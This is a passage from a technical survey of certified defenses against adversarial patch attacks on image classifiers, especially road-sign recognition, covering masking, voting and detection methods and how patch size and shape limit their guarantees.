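Certification has to check every pair of masks. Order doesn't matter, so there are 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases where both masks are the same. That makes 666 predictions, and all of them must be right. Saxena and colleagues also get 666 for road signs. Their images are 32 pixels wide, with a 5-pixel patch, a stride of 5 and masks 9 pixels wide, but the grid is still 6 by 6.

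The table applies the formula to other grids for the same 224-pixel photograph and 32-pixel patch.

| Masks per edge | Stride (pixels) | Mask width (pixels) | Share of the image under one mask | Predictions to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 | 33% | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 96 | 18% | 45 |
| 6 | 33 | 64 | 8% | 666 |
| 193 | 1 | 32 | 2% | about 694 million |

A coarse grid takes little computation, but two masks can hide more than half the image. With the finest grid, each mask is exactly the size of the patch, but certification takes too much computation to be practical. All these mask sizes depend on the defender's estimate of the patch size p, since a patch larger than the estimate could extend past the edge of every mask.

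When the defended classifier is in use, it rarely needs all 666 predictions, because most clean photographs take only the first 36. But an attacker can force many disagreements. For this case, Xiang and colleagues describe challenger masking, a variant that takes less computation. It picks one mask as the champion and another that gives a different label as the challenger, then classifies the image with both masks in place. If the result matches the challenger's label, the challenger replaces the champion. Otherwise, the challenger is eliminated. This repeats until only one label remains.

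A mask that hides the patch is never eliminated by a mask that gives a wrong label, because the prediction with both masks is correct and so matches the first mask's label. Two-mask correctness therefore certifies the same photographs as in double masking. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. Challenger masking has slightly lower clean accuracy than double masking, which accepts a dissenting label only if it stays the same under every second mask. Without this requirement, challenger masking is more likely to return a wrong dissenting label for a clean photograph that has no certificate.

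### Masking inside the network

PatchCleanser runs the entire network on every masked copy, although the copies are mostly identical. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoid some of this repetition in *PATCHCURE* by running the early layers only once. These layers produce a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds numbers describing part of the image. The defense, PatchCURE, then masks cells of this grid instead of pixels and runs only the remaining layers for each mask.

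For this to work, the patch's influence must not spread through the whole feature map before the masking starts. In an ordinary vision transformer, it spreads in the first attention layer, where each tile draws on all the others. PatchCURE therefore gives the early layers small receptive fields, like those in the networks behind PatchGuard and BagCert. In its transformer version, tiles in the early layers exchange information only within a group, such as a single column or a two-by-two block.

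The formula for the number of exposed features comes from PatchGuard. A photograph 224 pixels wide has 14 columns of tiles, each 16 pixels wide. If each group is a single column, a 32-pixel patch can reach (32 + 16 − 1)/16 columns, which rounds up to three. The other 11 columns hold exactly the same numbers as they would without the patch.

The mask formula now works in columns instead of pixels. A patch that corrupts three neighboring columns has 12 possible starting positions among the 14. With six masks, for example, the stride is 2 and each mask must be 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 columns wide. The masks run the full height of the map because the patch can corrupt a whole column, so no vertical grid is needed. Six masks make 21 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself, so certification needs only 21 predictions.

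The proof is still valid because it requires only that the right mask make the attacked input identical to the clean one. Here the input is the feature map. The early layers confine the damage to a known area of the map, and one of the masks hides that area.

The choice of where to split the network distinguishes PatchCURE. The transformer that Xiang, Wu and colleagues use has 12 attention layers. If they split it after the ninth, the first nine layers run once and the last three run once per mask. In the six-mask example, a photograph that gets the same prediction under every mask takes 9 + 6 × 3 = 27 layer runs. An undefended transformer takes 12, and PatchCleanser with 36 masks takes 432. Splitting before the first layer gives PatchCleanser. Splitting after the last layer leaves only an averaging step and a simple final classifier to repeat, so the defense is nearly as fast as an undefended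 network.

A later split weakens recognition, because a layer that works on one column at a time cannot relate the left side of a sign to the right side, and fewer layers remain to do so afterwards. The masks can also hide more. In the six-mask example, each removes 4 of the 14 columns, so two can remove 8. PatchCURE therefore brings back some of the disadvantages of voting on fragments, but the later layers can still combine information from everything left visible.

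### One round of overlapping masks

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CertMask*, try to do without the second mask. They place the masks so close together that exactly k of them completely hide any given patch, with k = 6 by default. For a 32-pixel patch they use 48-pixel masks, which are 16 pixels wider and taller than the patch. Three masks start in every 16 pixels horizontally and two vertically, so 3 × 2 = 6 masks hide each patch. A mask that runs off one edge continues at the opposite edge. On a 224-pixel photograph this makes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks.

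CertMask classifies one masked copy of the image for each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, where k is the number of masks that hide the sticker (here six), it returns that one. Otherwise it returns the majority label. The rule assumes that the six copies with the sticker hidden will all get the right label and that the sticker determines the other labels, so a label that appears exactly six times should be right.

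Lyu and colleagues present the coverage of the masks as sufficient for certification. But their four theorems deal only with geometry, such as when a mask hides a patch and how many masks are needed to hide every patch k times. None of them connects the classifier's labels to the correct answer. The rule returns the right label against a particular patch only in one of these cases:

- every masked copy gets the right label
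- the labels disagree, and the right label is the only one that appears exactly k times
- the labels disagree, no label appears exactly k times, and the right label is the most common

A guarantee requires one of the three to hold for every patch the attacker could use. Suppose the classifier labels the clean photograph correctly under any one mask, a condition that might be called one-mask correctness. Then it labels the six copies without the sticker correctly, so the right label appears at least six times. But the right label could appear seven times, or another label could appear exactly six times.

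This could easily happen to a stop sign. The classifier labels the six copies whose masks hide the whole sticker "stop". A neighboring mask leaves a strip of the sticker showing, at most 8 pixels wide. That may well be too narrow to fool the classifier, in which case this copy is also labeled "stop". If the other 1,169 copies are labeled "speed limit 45", no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns the majority label, which is wrong. A more careful attacker might also get the classifier to label exactly six copies "yield", and CertMask would then return "yield".

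A better counting rule would not solve the problem, because two different attacks can produce the same list of labels. For example, the classifier may output "stop" under every mask that hides one particular spot and "speed limit 45" under all the others. The photograph may show a stop sign with a sticker on that spot, or a speed limit sign with a sticker elsewhere whose pattern makes the classifier output "stop" whenever a mask hides that spot. Both clean photographs can satisfy one-mask correctness, so no rule based on the labels alone can be right in both cases. PatchCleanser gets the missing information by applying a second mask.

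CertMask requires less of the classifier on clean photographs than two-mask correctness does, because only one mask is in place at a time. But its guarantee of the right label also depends on the copies where the sticker is still visible. The classifier's labels on those copies must fall into one of the three patterns for every sticker an attacker could make. PatchCleanser has no such requirement, and tests on clean photographs with one mask at a time cannot show that a classifier meets it.

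Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's, but they do not spell out the test a photograph must pass. Their results suggest that the test was one-mask correctness, which requires only that every one-mask label be right. On ImageNet, a vision transformer had the same clean and certified accuracy whether they used one mask to hide each patch or repeated that mask layout six times. One-mask correctness would explain this, since repeating a mask repeats its label. One mask disturbs the classifier less than two, so more photographs would pass such a test even if the protection were no better. One-mask correctness supports a weaker guarantee, an alarm whenever the labels disagree, but it does not ensure the right label.

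The reduction in computation is also less clear than it looks. The default layout used by Lyu and colleagues always takes 1,176 predictions for a 32-pixel patch, while PatchCleanser, with its 36 masks, needs at most 666. Lyu and colleagues stress that their method's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. Challenger masking, which comes with a proof, already required computation proportional to the number of masks.

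### What the classifier must still recognize

PatchCleanser's proof uses only the classifier's labels on masked images. It makes no assumptions about layers, receptive fields or training, so the defender can use any image classifier and replace it when a better one appears. Xiang and colleagues tried a convolutional network, a vision transformer and ResMLP, which uses neither convolution nor attention. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give several labels to one image. PatchCURE limits the choice of classifier somewhat because it has to rebuild the early layers.

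The proof works for any classifier, but an image can be certified only if the classifier recognizes the object under every pair of masks. A large dog in the middle of a photograph usually stays recognizable, but a single mask can hide a small object completely. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser generally certified fewer photographs when the object was small. The type of object also matters. PatchCleanser certified every test photograph of a hamster but only 4% of those of the Appenzeller, a breed of dog.

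A road sign fills most of its cropped image, but the symbol that distinguishes it from other signs is usually near the center, where a single mask can hide it. Saxena and colleagues measured the effect by putting one mask at a time on GTSRB images and classifying them with a small, normally trained network. With a mask at the border, the network misclassified about 3% of the signs. With any of the four masks over the center, it misclassified 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test received a certificate, because the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask hides the digits.

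Training on masked images helps if enough of the symbol remains visible, but it cannot help if two masks hide everything that distinguishes one sign from another. In the earlier example, a 32-pixel photograph of a "30" sign and one of an "80" sign are identical except for the first digit. With Saxena and colleagues' grid, two masks, one above the other, can hide an area 9 pixels wide and 14 high. If the first digit is 8 pixels wide and 12 high and lies inside that area, the two masked photographs are identical. Any classifier must give them the same label, so at most one of the two signs can have a certificate.

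A 5-pixel sticker could never hide that digit, but the certificate fails because two masks, each larger than the sticker, can hide it together. With 28 masks along each edge instead of six, each mask would be only 5 pixels wide and no pair could hide the whole digit, but certifying one photograph would take 307,720 predictions.

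## Restored labels, alarms and images already attacked

PatchCleanser can certify at most one of the "30" and "80" signs in the earlier example because two masks together can hide the whole first digit. One mask cannot, since it is 9 pixels high and the digit is 12. A defense that applies only one mask at a time might therefore certify both signs, but with a weaker guarantee, because it would raise an alarm when the masked copies disagree without determining which label is right.

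This weaker promise is certified detection. PatchCleanser and the voting defenses offer certified recovery, in which the defended model D always returns the correct label y. Certified detection allows a second outcome:

D(x′) = y, or the alarm sounds, for every x′ in A(x).

### One mask is enough for an alarm

The simplest detector labels the unmasked image, then labels a masked copy for each mask in a covering set. It raises an alarm if any copy's label differs from the unmasked image's label. Suppose the classifier labels a clean photograph of a stop sign correctly under every mask. Whatever sticker an attacker adds, one of the masks hides it, and the classifier still labels that copy "stop". If the sticker makes the classifier label the unmasked image "speed limit 45", the two labels differ and the detector raises an alarm. With 36 masks, certification takes 36 predictions instead of PatchCleanser's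 666.

The detector never replaces the classifier's label, so clean accuracy is the same as without a defense. For this reason, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues think detection may be preferable in practice, although recovery is more desirable in principle (*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, 2022). But the detector can raise false alarms on images that nobody has attacked.

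*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first detector with a certificate. The defense labels copies of the image, each masked at a different position. The masks are two pixels wider and taller than the patch and start at every pixel, so there is always a 3 by 3 group of neighboring masks that each hide the whole patch. The labels are arranged in a grid, and each 3 by 3 group votes for a label if all nine copies agree on it, and otherwise abstains. If all the votes are for one label, the defense returns that label. If two labels receive votes, it raises an alarm.

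The attacker cannot influence the group whose masks hide the patch. If this group votes for the right label, the defense returns that label unless another group votes for a different one, which sets off the alarm. An image therefore gets a certificate if every group votes for the right label. If a group abstains, the guarantee does not hold, because a patch under its masks might turn all the other votes to the same wrong label without setting off the alarm.

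In the full version, a group votes for a label if its average confidence in that label, excluding the lowest of the nine scores, reaches a threshold. A lower threshold produces more votes, which closes gaps but causes more false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with 5 by 5 patches, one setting gave 92.4% clean accuracy and 43.8% certified accuracy, while another gave 78.8% and 77.6%. Clean accuracy was lower in the second setting because McCoyd and colleagues count false alarms as errors. They compare these results with lower figures from Chiang and colleagues, but Chiang's certificates guarantee the right label, while McCoyd's allow an alarm instead.

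### Signs that become ambiguous under a mask

Many signs fail the one-mask test. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows a GTSRB photograph of a 50 km/h sign that the classifier labels correctly when uncovered but labels 100 km/h under some of the masks. An attacker can place a patch in the area covered by one of those masks and design it so that the classifier also labels the whole image and all the other masked copies 100 km/h. The labels then all match, so the simple detector raises no alarm.

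Attacks can often exploit this weakness. Zhou and colleagues used patches covering 2% of the image to attack images that the simple detector had not certified. The attack got past the detector on more than a quarter of these images from GTSRB and almost all of those from ImageNet.

Their own detector, HiCert, also uses the classifier's confidence. It raises an alarm if any masked copy has a different label from the whole image or a confidence below a threshold τ. A clean image gets a certificate if every masked copy with a wrong label has confidence below τ.

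This works because the copy whose mask hides the patch is the same with or without the attack. If the model labels that copy correctly, the label differs from the wrong one it gives the whole image, which triggers the alarm. If it labels the copy incorrectly, its confidence is below τ, which also triggers the alarm.

The table gives results for GTSRB with patches covering 2% of the image. The classifier labels 97.5% of the clean signs correctly. The false-alarm rates follow from Zhou and colleagues' results for an older detector, PatchGuard++, because it certifies exactly the signs that HiCert classifies correctly without an alarm.

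| Detector | Certified accuracy | Read correctly with no alarm | False alarms among correctly read signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 74.3% | 74.3% | 24% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 69.0% | 29% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 91.7% | 54.1% | 45% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 96.6% | 39.9% | 59% |

At τ = 0.9, HiCert certifies almost every sign the classifier labels correctly, but it also raises an alarm for most of those signs when they carry no patch. At τ = 1, it would certify every image by raising an alarm for all of them. A detector's certified accuracy therefore means little without its false-alarm rate. HiCert's figures also aren't directly comparable with those for Minority Reports, because HiCert counts an image as certified even if the clean version sets off the alarm.

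Some of the extra alarms are useful because they catch ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet, the classifier correctly labeled 91.3% of the clean images that raised no alarm with the simple detector, and 97.5% of those that raised none with HiCert at τ = 0.8. HiCert can also certify images that the classifier mislabels before any attack. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning that the classifier labels as a no-limit sign. The simple detector might raise an alarm for the clean sign, but an attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and prevents the alarm. If the clean sign has a HiCert certificate, no patch within the limits can do this.

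### Alarms on demand

An attacker who can't get a wrong label past a detector can still trigger its alarm. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker could trigger it constantly, which would be a serious problem for a fully driverless car with nobody to take over.

The usual reply is that the car needs a safe way to drive without reading the sign, such as slowing down, using a speed limit stored in its map, or treating an unreadable sign at a junction as a stop sign. In their HiCert work, Zhou and colleagues send images that set off the alarm to such a fallback procedure, and they argue that safety-critical systems should accept more alarms in exchange for fewer silent errors. This seems right for a stop sign, since a needless stop usually delays the car by a few seconds and a missed one can cause a crash. The argument is less convincing on a fast road, where sudden braking is itself dangerous.

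The reply also depends on alarms being rare. With HiCert at τ = 0.8, nearly half of correctly read signs would trigger the fallback even without an attacker. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures in quick succession before making a final decision.

Adding a recovery defense does not stop the alarms by itself, because PatchCleanser restores a label when the masked copies disagree, and that disagreement also sets off the simple detector. The alarm would therefore sound whenever PatchCleanser restored a label, whether or not the label was correct.

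*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this conflict by running two recovery defenses, PatchCleanser and column voting. It returns PatchCleanser's label and raises an alarm if column voting gives a different one. Suppose both defenses label a clean image correctly. If at least one of them certifies it, a patch can change at most one of the two labels, so any wrong answer sets off the alarm. If both certify it, a patch can change neither label, so the car gets the right label with no alarm, a guarantee the paper calls unwavering certification.

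The full version also raises an alarm when PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label. A small change to PatchCleanser ensures that images with a recovery certificate never reach that exit. CrossCert also works out which wrong labels each defense could return for each patch position, and certifies detection if the two have none in common. On ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, it had a clean accuracy of 81.8% and these certified accuracies:

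- detection: 63.2%
- recovery: 57.8%
- unwavering certification: 39.5%

An attacker within the threat model therefore cannot cause an error or an alarm on 39.5% of the images. This share may well be lower for road signs, because voting cannot certify both the "30" and the "80" sign.

### Certifying the image the camera takes

All the certificates so far come from clean test images with known labels, but a car's camera frames are unlabeled, and someone may already have put a sticker on the sign.

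When the true label is missing, a defense can use its own output in the test instead. The certificate then means that no patch within the limits could change this output. *MRCert*, which credits the idea to Yatsura and colleagues, explains why such a certificate is useful even if the image already carries a patch. If an attacker turned x into x′ by changing one region, changing that region back turns x′ into x, so the clean image x is in A(x′). If no allowed patch can change the output for x′, the output for x must be the same, which means the defense has given the stickered sign the label it would have given the bare sign.

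Column voting can provide this certificate if the lead is large enough. In the earlier example with 32 strips and a 5-pixel patch, the required lead was 16 votes, ties aside. Suppose all 32 strips of a clean stop sign vote "stop", and a sticker changes five of those votes to "yield". The count is then 27 to 5, and the lead of 22 is enough to certify the stickered image. If the clean count had been 28 to 4, the same five changes would make it 23 to 9. "Stop" would still win, but its lead of 14 would be too small for a certificate.

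*MRCert* proves that PatchCleanser's test cannot certify an image whose label a sticker has already changed. When the test uses the classifier's output in place of the true label, it requires the whole image and every copy with one or two masks to have the same label. Suppose a clean stop sign passes, and a sticker then changes the label of the whole image to "speed limit 45". The mask that hides the sticker restores the label "stop", so the labels differ and the test fails, even when PatchCleanser recovers the right label. Leaving the whole image out of the comparison would help only if every mask, even one far from the sticker, stopped the sticker from changing the label. Requiring agreement under more masks would not help, because the sticker still shows in some of the copies.

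MRCert, the defense, instead uses different tests for clean and patched images. It goes through these steps in order:

1. If every copy with one or two masks has the same label as the whole image, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask that gives a label that stays the same under any two further masks, and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks that give a label that stays the same under any two further masks, and return that label.
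4. Otherwise, return the classifier's label for the whole image.

An image that stops at step 1 is certified if its label stays the same under any three masks. An image that stops at step 2 is certified if some mask gives a label that stays the same under any three further masks. Of these four masks, one hides the sticker already there, and another hides a possible second patch, because the certificate must hold for any further change within the limits. The other two are needed because MRCert might reach step 3 on an image with two patches, and whichever two masks it picked there would have to lead to the same label. Images that reach step 3 or 4 get no certificate.

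The MRCert team put patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image, on 500 ImageNet photographs. The undefended classifier misclassified 427 of them. For 150 of these (35.1%), MRCert returned the right label with a certificate computed from the patched photograph alone. PatchCURE could not do this for any of the 427. It returned the right label more often across all 500 photographs, for 67.6% compared with MRCert's 62.4%, but it could certify a label only when the undefended classifier also labeled the patched photograph correctly.

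The 35.1% was measured against one attack, which targeted the undefended classifier rather than MRCert's own procedure, so stronger patches might lower it. A guaranteed minimum has to come from clean test images. If a clean image keeps the same label under every combination of four masks, MRCert will give every patched version that label and a certificate. This held, with the correct label, for 38.7% of all ImageNet test images with 16-pixel patches and 15.6% with 32-pixel patches. A voting defense in the same comparison reached 30.5% and 12.1%, and its clean accuracy was about ten percentage points lower.

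Road signs are likely to be harder. In the grid that Saxena and colleagues used, four masks can hide a 14-by-14-pixel block in the middle of a 32-pixel image, which could cover most of the number on a speed limit sign.

### A stop sign that already has a sticker

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign with a sticker that makes the undefended classifier label it "speed limit 45". The sticker is within the size limit, and the car has no image of the sign without it. The table shows what each defense returns if it would have certified an image of the bare sign taken from the same spot.

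| Defense and certificate for the bare sign | Result for the stickered sign | What the car's software can conclude from this frame |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, recovery | "Stop" | The sign is probably a stop sign |
| HiCert, detection | An alarm | The label may be wrong, or the alarm may be false |
| CrossCert, unwavering | "Stop", no alarm | Two defenses agree, so the sign is probably a stop sign |
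| MRCert, four-mask test | "Stop", with a certificate | MRCert would also have read the bare sign as "stop" |

The software cannot check whether the bare sign would have qualified. If the bare sign would not have qualified, PatchCleanser may return "speed limit 45", HiCert may raise no alarm, and both of CrossCert's defenses may make the same mistake. These results would look the same as correct ones. MRCert may also return "speed limit 45", but it can certify that label only if it would have misread the bare sign as "speed limit 45" too. The car can therefore treat a missing certificate as an alarm, although many correctly read signs would also lack one.

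MRCert's certificate is valid only if the image is clean or carries a single patch within the size limit. A larger sticker may stick out from under every mask. The classifier could then keep predicting a wrong label, such as "Speed limit 45", under any three masks, and MRCert would certify it.

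## Patch size, shape and number

Like MRCert's, every certificate described so far depends on limits on the patch that the defender chooses in advance. Researchers usually assume one square patch covering about 1% to 3% of the image. *MRCert* still models the patch as a single square, as do Zhou and colleagues in *HiCert*.

Xiang and colleagues chose this setting for PatchCleanser partly so that they could compare results with earlier defenses that had used it, and partly because they considered it hard enough already.

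A certificate for a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel in the square may also leave some of them alone. A certificate for a 5-by-5-pixel square therefore covers a round sticker 5 pixels across, but not a strip 1 pixel high and 25 pixels long, although the strip has as many pixels as the square. If someone sticks a square on at a 45-degree angle, the defender needs a certificate for an upright square with twice its area.

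### A percentage of what?

A "2%" patch may cover 2% of the sign's surface, of the cropped image or of the whole camera frame, which are very different sizes. In a simple camera model, an object's width in pixels is the focal length (in pixels) times its real width, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide at 10 m is 1,000 × 0.75 / 10 = 75 pixels wide.

The table describes a 15 cm square sticker on a 75 cm stop sign as a car approaches. The frame is 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the crop fits tightly around the sign.

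| Distance | Sign width | Sticker width | Share of the crop | Share of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 25 pixels | 5 pixels | 4% | 0.001% |
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 15 pixels | 4% | 0.011% |
| 5 m | 150 pixels | 30 pixels | 4% | 0.043% |

The patch's share of the crop stays the same because the crop grows with the sign, but it depends on how tightly the detector draws its box. A margin of a tenth of the sign's width on every side reduces the share from 4% to 2.8%. The patch covers a larger share of the sign's surface, 4.8%, because an octagon leaves the corners of its box empty.

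Tests of sign classifiers measure patch size as a percentage of the cropped image's area. If a 75 cm sign exactly fills the crop, square patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of it are about 7.5, 10.6 and 13 cm wide.

The same percentages make little sense for road signs when applied to the whole frame. Two percent of a 1920 by 1080 frame is a square about 204 pixels wide, with more than seven times the area of the sign's box at 10 m. At any distance beyond about 3.7 m, such a patch could cover the entire sign and show a picture of the background in its place. No defense can recover evidence that is no longer in the image. Yatsura and colleagues, whose defense labels every pixel of a scene, note that even a person could not outline a small object under a patch. A defense for whole frames therefore needs a patch limit that depends on the size of the sign.

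### When a patch removes the difference between two signs

Even a small patch can hide the evidence inside a crop. In the earlier example, a "30" and an "80" sign, each photographed at 32 by 32 pixels, differ only in the first digit, which is 8 pixels wide and 12 high. An attacker with an 8-by-8-pixel patch, about 6% of the image, can cover the top two-thirds of the "3" with the top two-thirds of an "8". On the other photograph, the attacker can use a patch of the same size to replace the bottom third of the "8" with the bottom third of a "3", which makes the two attacked photographs identical.

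Any label a defense returns for this image is wrong for one of the two signs, so at most one of them can have a recovery certificate. The certificates failed with 5-pixel patches because of the strips or masks the defense used, but with 8-pixel patches no method can certify both signs.

Certified detection can handle larger patches, because the defense can raise an alarm for the ambiguous image. It reaches its limit at a 12-pixel square, 14% of the image, which can turn the "30" photograph into an exact copy of the clean "80" photograph. A detector could then protect the "30" sign only by also raising an alarm for the clean "80".

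### Two bars on a speed limit sign

Stickers in physical tests are often larger than 3% and rarely form one square. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, attached two printed horizontal bars to a real "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They designed the bars with the method Eykholt and colleagues had used on stop signs. They photographed the sign from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 m, and four normally trained networks classified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases.

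The same networks were right in 12 cases after a new kind of training that uses written descriptions of signs and provides no certificate. The test was small and used only one sign at close range. The team designed its attacks against fixed target models rather than the networks under test, so an attacker who targeted those networks directly might do better.

The shape of the bars matters as much as their area. Two bars that are each 3 pixels high and run the full width of a 32-pixel crop cover 19% of it, but in column voting all 32 vertical strips contain part of both bars. The attacker might change every vote, so no lead is large enough for a certificate.

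Horizontal strips do much better. If they are 4 pixels high, a bar overlaps only 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 of them. Two bars far apart overlap 12, so the required lead is 24 votes, ignoring ties, and a vote of 28 to 4 would be enough. But the defender would have to know which way the bars run, since vertical bars would overlap every horizontal strip.

Square blocks work the same way in both directions. With 4-pixel blocks, the two bars overlap 384 of the 1,024 blocks, the same share as with horizontal strips. But a block that small shows very little of the sign. Once the blocks are more than 6 pixels wide, the bars can overlap more than half of them, and no image can be certified.

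A defender might instead allow for one 14-pixel-wide square, which has the same area as the bars. With up to six mask positions along each edge, PatchCleanser's formula gives a stride of 4 pixels and masks 17 pixels wide. Two of these masks in opposite corners hide 574 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or 56%. Placed side by side across the middle, they hide a band 17 pixels high that probably contains all the digits of the speed limit. Few speed limit signs could pass this test, and the certificate still wouldn't cover the bars, because a 32-pixel bar doesn't fit inside a 14-pixel square.

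### A patch along the edge

The attack in *The Outline of Deception* fills a narrow ring along the sign's outline with a pattern that matches the sign's colors and texture, leaving the symbol unchanged. Image-segmentation software finds the outline, and a network trained for the task generates the pattern. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and the ring covers less than 10% of the pixels on average.

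The team tested the attack on 265 images of signs in 53 classes. The attack's best success rates against four classifiers were between 80% and 92%. The team also printed attacked signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 m away. These prints fooled their target classifier 78.3% of the time and three others 43% to 52% of the time.

A square that contains a ring-shaped patch covers much more of the image than the ring does. On a round sign 100 pixels across in a 128-pixel image, a ring 5 pixels wide around the edge covers about 9% of the image, but the smallest square that contains it covers 61%. Every vertical or horizontal strip that crosses the sign also crosses the ring.

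Even so, a defender who expects this attack may find the ring easier to handle than the bars. PatchCleanser's proof works with masks of any shape, and one ring-shaped mask could hide the whole patch without touching the digits. The classifier would then have to recognize the sign with both that mask and any other mask in the set applied. The mask would also need to be slightly wider than the patch, because the sign's position in the crop varies.

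### Several shapes and several patches

Chiang and colleagues were the first to test certificates for other shapes. They trained their networks against squares, then computed new certificates for rectangles, lines, diamonds and parallelograms with about the same number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy against 25-pixel patches was 30.3% for squares, 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangle. They describe the results as surprisingly good, but on handwritten digits certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. The training carried over to other shapes, though each new shape still needed its own certificate.

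Xiang and colleagues went further and let the attacker choose any upright rectangle covering up to 1% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. Thousands of shapes meet this limit, from thin lines to a 22-pixel square, but each fits inside at least one of six rectangles. In pixels, height first, these are 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. For example, a patch between 13 and 23 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide without exceeding 1%, so it fits inside the 23 × 38 rectangle. PatchCleanser uses the masks for all six rectangles together, so it doesn't need separate masks for every shape.

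If each of two patches has a mask that hides it, some pair of masks hides both. Certification against one patch requires the classifier to be right under every combination of two masks. For two patches, a pair takes the place of each mask, so the classifier must be right under every combination of four. With PatchCleanser's usual 36 masks, that raises the number of combinations from 666 to 82,251.

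The table shows the certified accuracy that Xiang and colleagues measured on 500 images from each dataset.

| Allowed patches | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any rectangle up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One 2% square | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

Splitting the same area into two patches reduces certified accuracy far more than enlarging one patch from 1% to 2%. The rectangle test also covers a limited range of rectangles, because a bar across the full width of the image can be at most 2 pixels high, or about 7 mm on a 75 cm sign, without exceeding 1%. The bars on the "Speed Limit 35" sign covered about 19 times the permitted area.

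For those bars, PatchCleanser could use full-width masks. With six masks on the 32-pixel crop, each must be 7 pixels high so that at least one fully covers a 3-pixel bar wherever it lies. Four of these masks together can hide 26 of the 32 rows.

Extra patches also make certification by voting harder. In the earlier example with 32 strips, a second 5-pixel patch can raise the number of exposed strips from 8 to 16, so the winning class needs a lead of 32 votes. Even a unanimous vote then certifies an image only if the tie-break favors the winning class.

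*Filtered-ViT* reports better results with several patches. Its defense filters the image to suppress unusual pixels, then uses the same kind of voting as the smoothed vision transformer of Salman and colleagues. On ImageNet, its "robust accuracy" was 53.2% with one patch covering 1% of the image and 46.3% with four, compared with 43.8% and 31.2% for the transformer without the filter.

These figures do not guarantee that level of protection, because the formula for the required lead counts only the strips that a single patch overlaps. The team also put the patches in the corners of the image, which favors column voting. If strips wrap around to the opposite edge, as in Levine and Feizi's method, four corner patches affect the same strips as one patch of twice the width. Four 22-pixel patches in the corners of a 224-pixel photograph overlap 62 strips that are 19 pixels wide. If the same patches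 were spread out horizontally, they could overlap 160 strips, enough to change the result of even a unanimous vote.

### Estimates that are too high or too low

Overestimating the patch size is safe, but fewer images can be certified. A large patch covers any smaller one inside it, so a certificate for the large patch also holds for the smaller one, as Xiang and colleagues note for PatchGuard.

Preparing for larger patches moderately reduces PatchCleanser's performance on everyday photographs. On ImageNet, it certified 62.1% of images against 32-pixel patches. If the defender allows for 64-pixel patches, which have four times the area, it certifies 46.1%, even if the real patch is smaller. Against 112-pixel patches, which are half the image's width, it certified 20.5%. Clean accuracy was still above 80% at that size, because PatchCleanser can return the majority label when some masks hide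 the object. It fell to 0.1% with 192-pixel patches.

Large patches also limit defenses for other tasks. For images with several labels, the certified score in *PatchDEMUX* falls almost to zero when patches cover 32% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* describes such patches as unlikely because people would easily notice them.

Underestimating the patch size is more serious because it breaks the proof. Suppose the defender allows for a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel photograph, but the sticker is 40 pixels wide. The masks are 64 pixels wide and mostly start 33 pixels apart. Along one edge, each mask fully hides the sticker in 25 starting positions, followed by up to 8 positions where no mask fully hides it. Over the whole image, at least one mask still fully hides the sticker in about 66% of positions.

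In those positions, the original argument still holds. But an attacker who knows the masks will aim for a gap, where part of the sticker shows in all 36 masked copies. If the sticker makes the classifier give all 36 copies the same wrong label, PatchCleanser returns that label immediately. An attacker on the street may miss the gap because the crop shifts slightly from frame to frame, but that isn't guaranteed. If the sticker is wider than 64 pixels, no mask can hide it completely, wherever the sticker is placed.

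### Defenses for an unknown size

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), which presents a voting defense called CostCert, criticizes masking defenses for needing to know the patch's shape and size to make the masked copies. A voting defense can instead count the votes first and then work out how large a patch each image withstands. With strips s pixels wide, a lead of L votes protects against patches up to L/2 − s + 1 pixels wide, ties aside. For example, with 4-pixel strips, a vote of 25 to 7 protects against patches up to 6 pixels wide, though someone still has to decide whether that width is enough. CostCert's own experiments also use single square patches.

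*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents IBCD, a method that tries to estimate the patch's size from the attacked image. IBCD repeats double masking with smaller and smaller masks until no first mask gives a label that stays the same under every second mask. It then returns the previous mask size as its estimate, on the assumption that the masks have become smaller than the patch.

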